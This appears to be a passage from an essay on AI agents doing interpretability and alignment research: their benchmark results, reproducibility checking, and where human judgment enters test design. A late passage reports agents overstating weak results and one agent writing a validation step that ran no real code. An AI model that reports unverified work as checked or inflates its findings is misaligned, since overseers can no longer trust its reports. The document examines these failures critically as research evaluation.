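Most of these tests use problems with known answers, so they could hardly show an agent discovering a mechanism that nobody had described. The closest case to such a discovery is the disputed heads in the box task, where the agent's descriptions led the researchers to evidence against a published account.

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes two examples of open-ended work by agents. Researchers gave one agent a model trained on DNA, an SAE and the genome of a bacterium, and asked it to find interesting features. It found a feature that responds to genes for ribosomal RNA, which Goodfire's researchers had already reported. Another agent found a direction in the weights of an image model that could be used to reduce unwanted memorisation. Goodfire called this result surprisingly useful, but it offers a way to change the model and doesn't explain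 how a circuit works.

Agents have a stronger record when someone supplies a good measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents develop training methods to reduce problems such as deception, as measured by public benchmarks. The best outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a lightly supervised Claude raised an SAE's F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97. One improvement came from an idea already in the researcher's code.

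Agents can also check research. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reruns the code behind interpretability studies. It was tested on 30 studies, 20 by agents and 10 by people, and found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had found, plus 51 others. Over 90% of the studies had at least one failure in reproducibility. The agent's standard was strict, since a study failed a check if it failed in any of three runs, but the researchers rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average. When the agent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, its agreement with them fell from over 80% to about 45%.

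*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a similar pattern on a larger scale. For twelve weeks, 936 agents wrote and reviewed studies, mostly about language models small enough for them to run. They checked results reliably when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas.

These results fit Chomsky's advice to concentrate on evaluation. Agents with a benchmark or code to rerun can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Researchers who want a description of an attention head have no equally good measure, so they rely more on human judgment.

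### Where human judgment enters

In Haklay and colleagues' study, people made important decisions before the agent's first experiment and after its last.

| Decision | What people chose | How to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Behaviours with a published explanation | Include behaviours nobody has explained |
| Tools | Attention patterns, logit lens, patching | Add or remove a tool |
| Instructions | Look for one role, and test position against content | Delete a hint and run the agent again |
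| Answer key | The roles in the original papers | Ask other experts, or plant the circuit |
| Judge | GPT-5 picks the closest role | Use other judges, or allow "none of these" |
| Level of description | One to three sentences on a general function | Ask for predictions on particular prompts |

The choice of tasks favours the agent. Researchers are more likely to publish a circuit if they have explained it, so a test built from published circuits leaves out behaviours they could not explain.

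The agent's instructions include advice that seems to come from earlier research. The agent is told to find out whether a head is "passing semantic or positional information", meaning the name itself or where it occurred. This distinction matters in the Mary and John circuit because the heads that steer the name movers away from "John" use both kinds of information. The instructions also require a single hypothesis that covers most of the prompts, which makes it hard to report that a head does two unrelated jobs.

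Harris was in a similar position when he applied the successor count to English. He knew the word "silo", so he could see that the cut in the middle of it was wrong, and he could choose corrections that gave better results. A model trained on descriptions of the Mary and John circuit also has a rough version of the answer in advance. In both cases, success on familiar material doesn't show how well the procedure would work without that prior knowledge. Planted or recently published circuits are better tests for agents, as Cherokee was for Harris's procedure.

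The informant in the pair test had a simple task, and a linguist could repeat the test with other speakers. The nearest equivalent to the informant in circuit analysis is the network itself, which produces a new prediction whenever the agent patches a head. GPT-5's task as judge is less clearly defined. It has to decide whether "identifies the person who isn't acting" means the same as "copies the recipient's name", and another judge might be more or less generous.

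Researchers can still check such a judge if they state its task. Khan and colleagues used two judges from different companies, published the grading scale, and compared the judges' grades with those of human raters, which were largely similar. Haklay and colleagues printed the agent's instructions in full but not the judge's, although their code is public.

Once researchers have stated a choice, they can also estimate its effect. HyVE's testing stage and separate observation stage both reflect human ideas about how to do research. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Claude's accuracy at identifying tasks fell from 0.75 to 0.65. Without the separate observation stage, it fell to 0.57.

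The judgment a model absorbs from training is harder to isolate. Researchers can check whether a model remembers a circuit by asking it to recite it, but they can't remove everything the model has read about what attention heads tend to do. In the box task, for example, Claude had no memory of the circuit and still guessed its general design.

Agents also lack some judgment that people find hard to put into words. Goodfire mentions knowing when to accept a negative result and when a result looks too good to be true. Its agents tended to read results too optimistically, and sometimes described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal" or mistook a bug for a breakthrough. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, an agent working on a task like the Mary and John sentence wrote a validation step that ran no real code.

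Goodfire now uses a second model to check the first one's work for errors, which turns part of the human judgment into instructions that people can read and change. Its researchers still check the results themselves, and they say the time this takes is the main limit on how many experiments they can give to agents.
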